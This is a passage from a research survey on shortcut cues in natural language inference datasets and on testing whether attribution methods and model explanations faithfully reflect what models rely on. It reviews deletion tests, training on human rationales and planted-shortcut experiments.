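A hypothesis-only test would miss several shortcuts, including word overlap. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists such shortcuts with the label each favours. Overlap above 0.8 favours entailment, as does a hypothesis more than five words shorter than its premise, while overlap below 0.2 favours neutral. Ignatev and colleagues found that a simple overlap score predicted labels better on the Hard pairs than on the Easy pairs. Removing one kind of shortcut can evidently leave another in place, or even strengthen it.

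In an extreme case from *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, so that the pair of words determined the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction and A with D neutral. Neither word predicts the label alone, so a classifier that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance using the code. A model that sees both can get every label right without understanding either sentence.

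They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. BERT was 88.3% accurate with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so BERT now got right 15% of the pairs it had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. In one of them, the premise is "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". BERT answered "entailment" from the hypothesis alone and "contradiction" when "camera" was added. Similar training examples described children smiling at cameras.

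If a full-input model used the same shortcut, a faithful explanation would mark "camera" and "crying", while a person would probably highlight "smiling" and "crying". F1 would be 0.50, but premise recall would be 0 because the explanation misses "smiling". An auditor who checked only whether the explanation marks any premise word would see nothing wrong. Feng and colleagues show only that the shortcut is available, since their model never saw the rest of the premise.

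Their warning applies to some recent datasets. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that two trained models did much worse with the hypothesis alone and concludes that the dataset has no hypothesis-only artifacts. But RoBERTa's accuracy also drops from 91% to 70% when it sees only the hypothesis on SNLI, which has many such artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models scored between 21 and 29 on F1 without the premise, below the 33 expected from guessing. A model that gives every pair the same label scores about 17 on a balanced three-label test, so scores this low may come from models giving most pairs the same label and are weak evidence that the cues are missing.

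### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. People now often give the task to a large language model with only an instruction, and some also use language models to write the training data.

The data have not improved since SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak found that a simple classifier using only ten words correctly labeled more than 60% of each of their three machine-written datasets, while the same method barely beat the baseline on SNLI. A BERT model trained on SNLI's hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own. Training a small classifier on such data would therefore expose it to much the same cues as in SNLI, but stronger.

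The most detailed current evidence on the models comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who tested eight large language models on damaged inputs. They measured the share of above-chance performance that survives the damage:

share kept = 100 × (accuracy on damaged input − chance) / (accuracy on intact input − chance)

Where they could, they also corrected for a side effect of removing words. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI pairs. Its raw accuracy suggested that it kept 22% of its performance, but the figure was 49% after they subtracted its general preference for each answer. This supports Elazar and colleagues' worry that models react to damaged text in ways that have little to do with the missing information.

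With the premise removed, the six models that had such corrected scores kept 17 to 39% of their performance on MultiNLI. OLMo 3 32B kept the most, with an accuracy of about 56%. This is slightly higher than the 54.3% that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got from a simple classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses, although OLMo was given only an instruction.

They compared these results with those on ANLI, the dataset introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), for which people wrote hypotheses intended to fool strong models. Without nouns, the seven language models that answer directly kept 36 to 70% on MultiNLI and only 14 to 29% on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the difference to MultiNLI's cues. Without a premise, however, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer 30B kept a larger share on ANLI than on MultiNLI. For GPT-4o, the figures were 37% and 26%.

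Some weak cues remain in ANLI, but prior knowledge may also matter, since much of ANLI is based on Wikipedia. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of invented citations, describes an earlier finding of "attestation bias", in which language models wrongly label a hypothesis as entailed because its content is familiar from their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found something similar with yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset in which the questions contain no useful cues. Without the evidence passages, five models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they had already learned the answers. A faithful explanation of such an answer would leave out the passage, which is where a person would mark the evidence. Disagreement would again be correct, but it would be caused by prior knowledge rather than an artifact.

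To separate the effect of cues from that of memorised test items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new pairs from sentences published after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its known cues. The classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses got 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style pairs right and 41.9% of the cue-free ones, so the instructions removed much of the signal. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50 to 75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37 to 57%). Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", reversed the order in all seven models tested. They kept 42 to 59% of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 62 to 74% on the cue-free ones. The reversal is good evidence that the models can use these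 particular cues.

Evidence that the models rely on the cues when the sentences are intact is much weaker. The eight models labelled 93 to 98% of the intact cue-free pairs correctly, only one to five points less than the MultiNLI-style pairs, so they rarely need the cues, at least on pairs this easy. Small differences between the two styles mean little, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only pairs on which the volunteers' labels matched the intended one, usually with a single volunteer per pair, and because the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

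On MultiNLI itself, the results varied by model. If a model relies on hypothesis cues, damaging the input should hurt it less on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier gets right. Qwen3.8-27B and both OLMo models showed this pattern. OLMo 3 32B, for example, lost 18 points less on such pairs when the premise was removed. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern when nouns were removed and no reliable difference otherwise. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, showed no reliable difference in any condition. Grok also kept similar shares on MultiNLI and ANLI without nouns (43% and 38%), but this is one model on 400 items per dataset.

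The assumption that the model relies on shortcuts therefore holds best for classifiers trained on SNLI, MultiNLI or similar data, where swapping premises shows directly that many predictions ignore the context. For a current language model, an auditor would have to establish this reliance for the particular model and even the particular premise-hypothesis pair. A model that can infer the label without a cue such as "never" may still use the cue when it is present. Testing the model on damaged inputs cannot show whether it does, but editing the premises might.

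## Evidence from comparing models with human rationales and training on them

Deleting a whole premise is a crude test, because people regard only a few of its words as evidence. A finer test is to delete only the words people highlighted as their rationale, or keep only those words, and see how the model's prediction changes. This uses no attribution method, so a poor result must come from the model, the highlights or the deletion test itself.

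### Human highlights in the deletion tests

Carton and colleagues ran these tests on six datasets: e-SNLI, two sets of film reviews, a reading-comprehension set, a fact-checking set and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. They trained logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM (a recurrent neural network) and RoBERTa on each dataset. They scored both sufficiency and comprehensiveness on a scale where higher is better and 1 is the maximum.

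RoBERTa was the most accurate model, yet on five of the six datasets the human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest. Their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa, highest on e-SNLI, and far lower for the older models. Both results would follow if the older models' confidence changed little when words were removed. Such a model would score well on sufficiency because it keeps its prediction when given only the highlights, and poorly on comprehensiveness because it also keeps its prediction without them. High sufficiency is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the words people highlight.

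The e-SNLI pair about the man on the couch is an extreme case. On this scale, its two highlighted verbs, "sits" and "laying", had a comprehensiveness of 0.999 and a sufficiency of 0.002. Carton and colleagues count this as a failure of the metric, because the verbs are enough for a person but the model has not learned that they conflict. However, the annotator did not highlight "man" or "couch", and without those words nothing indicates that the verbs describe the same man. The model's prediction clearly depended on the highlighted verbs, and it may have been reasonable for it to depend on other words too.

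The model's default answer distorted some scores as well. For one Wikipedia comment without an attack, annotators highlighted nothing, and this empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971. Carton and colleagues correct for such defaults by comparing each score with what an empty input would produce:

corrected sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

corrected comprehensiveness = C / C₁

S and C are the uncorrected scores, S₀ is the sufficiency of an empty rationale, and C₁ is the comprehensiveness of a rationale that covers the whole input. Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 0.95 on the full pair and 0.85 on the highlights, so S is 0.90. If the label is the model's default and gets 0.70 on an empty input, S₀ is 0.75 and the corrected score is 0.60. If the label gets only 0.10 on an empty input, S₀ is 0.15 and the corrected score is 0.88. The correction matters for e-SNLI, where RoBERTa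 had a strong bias toward "neutral".

RoBERTa had also not been trained on such fragments. When Carton and colleagues retrained it on highlighted words alone, its accuracy on e-SNLI's fragments rose significantly. That gain is hard to interpret because only neutral pairs have no highlighted premise words. A model retrained on the highlights can therefore learn to label a pair neutral whenever its premise is empty, without using the meaning of any words.

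Carton and colleagues suggest that a human rationale can fail the tests either because it misses something relevant or because the model misuses the evidence, perhaps because it learned spurious associations. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The scores also kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had levelled off, so two equally accurate versions of a model can differ in how much they depend on the human evidence.

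### Annotators' explanations and integrated gradients

Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, compared human explanations with the output of an attribution method. They trained eight NLI models on a mixture of SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and a fact-checking dataset, and scored each input word with integrated gradients. The human explanations came from ANLI, whose annotators wrote why their label was correct and why they thought a model had been fooled. The study counted a word as important to the annotator if it appeared in the explanation and was not a stop word such as "the".

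For each item, they correlated the two sets of scores. They then repeated this with an explanation written for some other item and subtracted the result, using a standard transformation (arctanh) that makes correlations suitable for averaging:

alignment = tanh(mean of [arctanh(r with own explanation) − arctanh(r with random explanation)])

The subtraction removes agreement that any explanation would produce, for example because a model always gives high scores to words in certain positions. Since ANLI's annotators wrote explanations only when they had fooled a model, Prasad and colleagues measured alignment only on items that the model under study got wrong. For 60 of these items, three of the researchers also marked which words each annotator seemed to consider important.

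| Model | Alignment, word matching | Alignment, hand marking (60 items) | ANLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.21 | 0.39 | 48.0 |
| BERT-large | 0.18 | 0.27 | 49.2 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.17 | 0.33 | 52.3 |
| Recurrent network | 0.12 | 0.29 | 40.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.11 | 0.31 | 50.5 |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.07 | 0.20 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.04 | 0.21 | 55.4 |
| Bag of words | 0.01 | 0.04 | 35.8 |

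BERT-base had the highest alignment, while the alignment of ELECTRA-large, the most accurate model, was not significantly different from zero with word matching. Within each family, the smaller model aligned better than the larger one. Several things could produce low alignment besides large models reasoning less like people.

Part of the problem is the human side of the comparison. Word matching correlates with hand marking at only 0.24, and with hand marking, ELECTRA-large's alignment rises to 0.20 and becomes significant. The choice of items also matters, because all of them are errors, and a faithful explanation of a wrong answer need not match the evidence for the right one. Prasad and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring the sign of the attribution scores, so that words pushing the model away from the correct label also count as important. But the annotators were guessing why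 the model they had fooled went wrong, and these eight models may fail for different reasons.

The attribution method is the remaining possible source of error. Prasad and colleagues chose integrated gradients for its mathematical guarantees, but noted that there is no consensus on which method to use. Tests with planted shortcuts have shown that integrated gradients has weaknesses on BERT. Using it for all eight models does not guarantee a fair comparison, because it may be less accurate for some models than for others. The random-explanation baseline does not remove every bias either. An annotator's explanation tends to repeat the unusual nouns in the item, so a method that favoured unusual nouns would match an item's own explanation better than a random one.

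If low alignment indicates reliance on shortcuts, better-aligned models should score higher on HANS, a test set designed to detect whether models infer entailment from word overlap. A model that does so would accept "The cat chased the dog" as following from "The dog chased the cat". Prasad and colleagues found no significant correlation between HANS scores and any of their three versions of the alignment score (r between −0.21 and 0.23). The differences in alignment may be real differences between the models, but the study doesn't rule out that they came from its attribution method, integrated gradients. Repeating the analysis with a second method would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

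### Correct labels with few correct reasons

Models can also be trained to produce explanations like those people write. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write e-SNLI explanations from the hypothesis alone and graded its first 100 test explanations by hand. The explanations scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for those that gave only some of the necessary reasons. A separate network with the same kind of encoder, trained to predict labels from the hypothesis, got 66 of the same 100 right. Camburu and colleagues conclude that it is about ten times harder to produce correct explanations from artifacts than correct labels.

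A cue helps less with explaining a label than with guessing it, because the explanation needs information from the premise. "Sleeping" is enough to guess "contradiction", but only the premise states what the dogs are really doing. The tenfold ratio also partly reflects how poor the explanations from 2018 networks were. A network that saw both sentences predicted 80 of the 100 labels correctly, but only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 pairs were correct. It therefore explained about 28 of the 100 pairs correctly, roughly four times as many as without the premise, and most of its explanations were still wrong.

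Good explanations are thus evidence that some part of the system has processed the premise, but not that the label depends on it. In the network that saw both sentences, one component chose the label, and another received that label and wrote a justification. If the first component answers "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" and the second writes "Dogs cannot run and sleep at the same time", the explanation correctly states why the sentences contradict each other, but not why the model chose the label. Accuracy was practically the same with explanations (83.96%) as without them (84.01%), as one would expect if the model chose labels the same way in both cases.

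Camburu and colleagues also reversed the order, so that one network generated an explanation and a second predicted the label from it alone. With attention, 64.27% of the explanations were correct, and Camburu and colleagues suggest that this design gives more confidence that correct labels have the right reasons. But the wording of an e-SNLI explanation easily reveals the label, since a network given only human explanations recovered 96.83% of the labels. The first network could therefore use a cue to determine the label and then encode that label in the explanation's wording, much like the selector that used "Iran" and then output "disappointed".

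The position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that people give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly altered. It argues that a plausible rationale likewise shows that a system can generate rationales, which is useful for some purposes, but does not identify where a decision came from.

### Training for agreement

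Explanation regularisation adds human rationales to the training objective. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, combine three losses, quantities that training tries to reduce:

total loss = task loss + α_f × faithfulness loss + α_p × plausibility loss

A predictor chooses the label, and an explainer scores each word. The plausibility loss penalises the explainer when its scores differ from the human highlights. The faithfulness loss penalises the predictor if deleting the explainer's top-scoring words doesn't lower the predictor's confidence, or if keeping only those words does. The weights α_f and α_p set how much these two additional losses, faithfulness and plausibility respectively, count in training.

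Training a model on human rationales can increase its agreement with them for two reasons. The predictor may have started to use the evidence people use, or the explainer may have learned what people highlight while the predictor uses the same evidence as before. An early study, *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), trained a classifier's attention on human rationales and found that people judged the resulting explanations to be better. This finding doesn't distinguish between the two reasons, because people would also judge the explanations to be better if the explainer had only become more persuasive.

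One version of UNIREX is a pure case of the second kind. Its explainer and predictor are separate networks, and training omits the faithfulness loss, so the human highlights never influence the predictor. Averaged over five datasets, this version agreed most with the human highlights and was the least faithful of all the methods trained on them. On SST, a set of film-review snippets, it scored 0.142 for comprehensiveness and 0.255 for sufficiency (lower sufficiency is better on UNIREX's scale). Integrated gradients without training on highlights did about as badly, with 0.119 and 0.258. Adding the faithfulness loss to UNIREX improved its scores to 0.319 and 0.167.

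Chan and colleagues also tried an approach without a trained explainer. They fixed in advance which words would count as the explanation and trained the predictor to depend on them.

| Words used as the explanation on SST | Agreement (area under precision-recall curve, %) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 100.0 | 0.232 | 0.249 |
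| Words people did not highlight | 20.5 | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Random words | 44.9 | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Words chosen by integrated gradients | 48.1 | 0.292 | 0.171 |

The human highlights match human rationales perfectly by definition, yet they were less faithful than the words chosen by integrated gradients, even though training had pushed the predictor toward the highlights. Deleting them hurt the predictor no more than deleting words people had not highlighted, although the effect of deleting the highlights varied considerably between runs. Training the predictor to use the human evidence evidently worked only in part.

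A2R+P, a system trained on highlights, agreed well with human rationales. In a user study, Chan and colleagues showed five people its highlights for 50 snippets and asked whether the system had predicted a positive or negative review. They were right 41.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The system had often predicted the wrong label while highlighting words that support the right one. Its predictor sees only the highlighted words, so the highlights accurately showed its input but misled people about its prediction.

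Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, describe two ways such select-then-predict systems go wrong. In beer reviews labelled for smell, comments about taste also predict the label because good brands tend to do well on both. In their toy model, where each link in the chain from taste to smell label holds 90% of the time, a beer that tastes good has a positive smell label 75.6% of the time. A system that learns this correlation will highlight taste words, and Liu and colleagues point out that such highlights can be less plausible but still report the predictor's behaviour faithfully. In the second case, the explainer works out the label itself and selects a "-" from every negative review and from no positive one, so the predictor only has to check for the dash.

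Their remedy penalises any remaining link between the label and the unselected words, and it raised agreement with human rationales by up to 13.7% over earlier methods. This gain is more informative than agreement from a system trained on highlights, because their method does not learn from human rationales and so cannot have gained by copying them.

### Tests outside the training data

In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) train the predictor and explainer together, so the predictor's errors also adjust which words the explainer selects. With regularisation for both agreement and faithfulness, F1 on e-SNLI rose from 0.254 to 0.792, comprehensiveness rose from 0.243 to 0.329, and sufficiency improved from 0.205 to 0.059. They conclude that the model relies on the highlighted words.

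The deletion scores support that conclusion less than they seem to, because training optimised them directly. A predictor could learn to lose confidence whenever the important words appear to have been removed, and still use a hypothesis cue when the sentences are intact. REFER's errors also give some reason for caution, because its highlights remained fairly similar to human ones even though they supported the model's answer less well. When the model predicted the wrong label, its highlights matched the human ones with an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for correct predictions. Sufficiency was clearly worse on the errors (0.157 against 0.049), although comprehensiveness hardly changed.

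Accuracy on new kinds of data is a better test. A predictor that has stopped relying on a shortcut should become more accurate where the shortcut fails, and an explainer that merely looks right cannot produce that improvement. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained on e-SNLI and found that accuracy fell slightly on MultiNLI, HANS and a set of MultiNLI pairs with small edits that change the correct label.

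Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, got better results with a simpler method that has no separate explainer. They changed where BERT directs its attention when it gathers information for the label. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the written explanation is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". Apart from stop words, four words in the pair also occur in the explanation ("dog" twice, "swims" and "sleeping"), so each gets a target of 1/4 and all other words get 0. Training then adds the squared differences between attention and target to the usual loss:

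total loss = task loss + (λ / H) × Σ (attention − target)²

The sum runs over all words and over the H supervised attention heads, which are parallel attention units. The main experiment supervised three heads. The penalty's weight is λ. BERT receives no explanations at test time.

| Test set | REFER, no regularisation | REFER, regularised | BERT | BERT, supervised attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
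| SNLI | 90.47 | 90.33 | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI, Hard pairs | – | – | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MultiNLI | 74.65 | 74.10 | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| MultiNLI, edited to change the label | 82.66 | 82.11 | – | – |
| HANS | 67.09 | 66.06 | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI | – | – | 31.81 | 31.41 |

(Accuracy in %; for BERT, the MultiNLI row gives the validation set with the same genres as the training data.)

Stacey and colleagues averaged their results over 25 runs. The gains on SNLI, its Hard pairs and MultiNLI remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but the gain on HANS did not, and there was no gain on ANLI. When they shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence as a control, accuracy fell below that of ordinary BERT on SNLI, the Hard pairs and MultiNLI, so the benefit came from which words people had chosen, not from the extra penalty. The supervised model also attended more to the premise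 and less to punctuation and stop words.

This is the best evidence here that training on human reasons can change what a predictor uses, but the change is small. Ordinary BERT is 10.4 points less accurate on the Hard pairs than on SNLI as a whole, and the supervised model is 10.0 points less accurate. If shortcuts account for much of that gap, the supervised model still uses most of them. Earlier attempts to improve NLI models with explanations had mostly failed. Stacey and colleagues also retested LIREx, a pipeline that learns from the e-SNLI highlights and writes an explanation for each possible label. A developer who looked only at SNLI as a whole would have seen a gain of 1.02 points, but LIREx gained nothing on the Hard pairs and lost 0.85 points on MultiNLI.

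The highlights probably limit what this training can do. When people highlight a word that is also an SNLI cue, such as "sleeping" or "old", training a model to use that word does not stop the model from using it as a cue. For neutral pairs, training on highlights that contain no premise words even teaches the model to ignore the premise. Written explanations are less restrictive, since annotators could mention words from either sentence.

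Chan and colleagues instead tested how well the explainer transfers. They took systems trained on film reviews and applied them to hate speech, offensive language and irony without further training. The predictors did poorly. The version with separate networks and all three losses had an F1 of about 10 out of 100 on hate speech, yet its explanations did better in the deletion tests than those from integrated gradients. An explainer can thus describe a predictor fairly well on a task the predictor cannot do, so good deletion scores on new data don't show that the predictor has found the right evidence.

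### Highlights from language models

Researchers now make similar comparisons with large language models, which can list the words they identify as important. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) compares such lists with human rationales, attribution scores and a random baseline. It treats the human rationales as the ground truth, which is sound for measuring how plausible the models' lists are. But a high score would not show that the model had used the listed words, because a model trained on a great deal of human reasoning can predict what a person would mark.

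Scores from different studies are also hard to compare, even on the same dataset. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies explanations across languages, takes its human evidence for e-SNLI from the written explanations, not the highlights. It finds the longest word sequences that an explanation shares with the premise or hypothesis and counts them all as evidence. In the pair about the swimming dog, this would include "dog" in both sentences. The e-SNLI instructions discouraged highlighting words that the two sentences share, so an annotator who followed them might have highlighted neither. A model that lists only "swims" and "sleeping" could therefore score 1 against the highlights and less against the explanation.

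One experiment in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) avoids the problem of imitation. It trained Llama-2-7B, now an old model, on labels without rationales, then used a gradient-based attribution method to find which words mattered. In three e-SNLI examples, the method picked out the words people had highlighted: "dog" and "cat" in one, "twins" in another, and "grazes" and "touching" in the third. The model had no human highlights to copy during this training, so the match probably reflects what it learned about the task.

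However, these are only three examples, and two of them are compatible with a shortcut. "Cat" is one of SNLI's contradiction cues. "Twins" is the only highlighted word in its pair, which is common for neutral pairs. If that pair is neutral, a model that used only the hypothesis could produce the same match.

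## Evidence from planted shortcuts: testing explanations against a known answer

To check whether an attribution method is faithful, researchers need to know what the model relied on. They usually don't know this for a model trained on ordinary data, and attribution methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four common methods on the same BERT prediction for a film-review snippet that contains the name "eastwood". One method gave the name the highest score in the snippet, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model judged films by famous names could not tell from these scores whether it did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same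 prediction was below 0.5.

### Why deletion tests do not settle the matter

Deletion tests can't reliably decide between the methods because their results depend on how they remove words, as the second experiment by Ju and colleagues shows. They trained BERT on film-review snippets and compared three attribution methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records how the prediction changes. Marg replaces the word with others that BERT rates as likely in its place. HEDGE divides the sentence into spans and scores each span by how clearly the model favours its prediction when padding replaces the other words.

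Ju and colleagues then changed the 20% of words that each method ranked highest, by deleting them or replacing them with likely alternatives. They measured the average fall in the model's confidence and the area under the curve of its confidence as they changed more words. In two more tests, they padded the words that each method rated unimportant.

| Method | Deleting: fall in confidence (higher is better) | Deleting: area (lower is better) | Replacing: fall in confidence (higher is better) | Replacing: area (lower is better) | Padding unimportant words: two scores (higher is better) |
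|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | **0.526** | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.935, 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | **0.391** | **0.617** | 0.928, 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | **0.978, 0.984** |

Leave-one-out scored best when the test deleted words, and Marg scored best when the test replaced them. Ju and colleagues explain that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes only one word is identical to leave-one-out, so it measures how similar the other methods are to leave-one-out. HEDGE's result is a weaker example than this reversal, because padding the unimportant words tests whether the remaining words are sufficient, which is a different question.

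Researchers still rely on such tests for large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses deletion curves and measures of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets, but the comparisons used two measures that are both based on changing the input.

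### The planted-shortcut protocol

Bastings and colleagues avoid the problem by training a model to rely on words they have chosen. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of cue that an attribution method ought to find.
2. Copy texts from a real dataset, insert the cue, and give each copy the label that the cue dictates. Add these copies to the training data, making it 20% larger, and build a test set in which every text contains the cue.
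3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another of the same type on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. Check that the first model relies on the cue.
5. Have each attribution method rank the words in the synthetic test texts.
6. Count how often the planted tokens come out on top.

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of cue, using tokens (here called A, B and C) that did not occur in the original data. With the single-token cue, A means label 0 and B means label 1. With the token-in-context cue, A and B have those meanings only if C is also in the text. With the ordered-pair cue, A before B means label 0, and B before A means label 1. For the cues that need two tokens, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary training texts without changing the label, so that the model could not rely on a lone token.

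They planted each cue in short film-review snippets, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and trained BERT and an LSTM on each version. On the synthetic test sets, the models trained with the cue were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained without it were 50% accurate. This is strong evidence of reliance, because the label there depends only on the cue. A glowing review that contains the cue for "negative" counts as negative, so a model can be right almost every time only if the cue overrides the rest of the text. On ordinary texts, planting the cue reduced accuracy by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the three cues.

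Two measures compare a method's ranking with the planted tokens. If the cue has k tokens, then for each text

precision at k = (number of planted tokens among the k highest-ranked tokens) / k

rank = position of the lowest-ranked planted token

and both are averaged over the test set. A method that puts one token of an ordered pair first and the other thirteenth has a precision of 0.5 and a rank of 13. The rank shows how far down the list a developer would have to read to see the whole cue.

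### Which methods found the cue

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
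| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, masked or unknown word as baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

(Mean precision over the three datasets. Integrated gradients uses the model's output before its conversion to a probability, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.)

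For BERT, the simplest method, taking the L2 norm of the gradient, was the best. The gradient for a word is a list of several hundred numbers, one for each dimension of the vector that represents the word, and these have to be combined into a single score. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so 3 and −4 give 5. Its precision was between 0.87 and 1.00 on all nine combinations of dataset and cue. Taking the mean instead gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46, perhaps because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Gradient times input, which multiplies each number by the matching entry in the word's vector and adds up the results, had a precision of 0.29 to 0.59.

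Integrated gradients scored from 0.10 to 0.99 on BERT, depending on the dataset, the cue, the baseline and whether it explained the raw output or the probability. This variation makes the alignment scores from Prasad and colleagues uncertain. LIME found nearly every single-token cue, but its precision on two-token cues was between 0.59 and 0.88.

The ranking was different for the LSTM. Gradient times input found every single-token cue, while the L2 norm typically found only one token of each two-token cue. A method that worked on a simple cue didn't always work on a harder one. The precision of gradient times input on the LSTM fell from 1.00 to 0.35 on long reviews when the cue needed a second token for context.

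These differences matter in an audit. Bastings and colleagues mention another group that looked for a single planted token in film reviews and found it only 12 to 13% of the time. They attribute the low rate to the group's use of averaged gradients. An auditor with the same settings could easily have concluded that the model had no such shortcut. However, the numbers in the table come from one training run per model, so small gaps between methods may not be reliable.

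For these texts, the correct explanation consists of tokens that nobody would mark as evidence, so the invented "zq" example holds for real models too. An agreement score would rank the L2 norm, which is almost always right on BERT, below a method that missed the tokens and marked some sentiment words instead. The evidence that the models use these tokens comes from their accuracy, not from an attribution method. But these tests don't show how often ordinary models differ from people, because the experimenters created the difference.

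### Making the cue unavoidable

A model need not use a planted cue if the original text predicts the label just as well. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier test that used pictures of dogs on one background and birds on another. A model could classify those pictures accurately from the animal alone or the background alone, so it was wrong to assume that a correct explanation had to mark the background.

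They solve this by weakening the original evidence. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a cue that matches the resulting label. Without the cue, no model's expected accuracy can exceed max(r, 1 − r). If r is 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the label, so any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the cue.

In one experiment, researchers randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, so it was clearly using the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3%.

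Attention may still play a part in the prediction. The LSTM combines each word with its neighbours before attention is applied, so attention on "beer" may carry information about the "the" in front of it. But someone reading the weights as a heat-map would miss the shortcut. In a variant where only the articles in the first half of a review matched the label, their share of attention averaged 15.9% across runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, so single runs could have supported very different conclusions about attention.

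Zhou and colleagues also tested systems that select some words and predict the label from those alone. When all the articles matched the label, most of these systems selected them almost perfectly. When only half did, the systems also selected many of the articles that carried no information about the label, and a reader would naturally conclude that those mattered too.

Cues that consist of something missing are harder for attribution methods to explain. Zhou and colleagues planted visual cues, such as watermarks, in photographs of birds, and attribution methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) reports a similar result for features inside a language model, using pairs of texts with a known difference. Attribution located inserted sentiment fairly well (0.79 on a scale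 where 0.5 is chance) but deleted sentiment hardly at all (0.52). In NLI, a model might answer "entailment" partly because the hypothesis contains no negation, and highlighting words cannot show that.

Xie also found that attribution methods agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects of changing the features. An auditor who runs several similar methods and gets the same answer may therefore have only one piece of evidence. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real audit, in which the auditor trains a model that has to use a known feature and checks that the planned method finds it.

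### Rarer cues and a look inside the model

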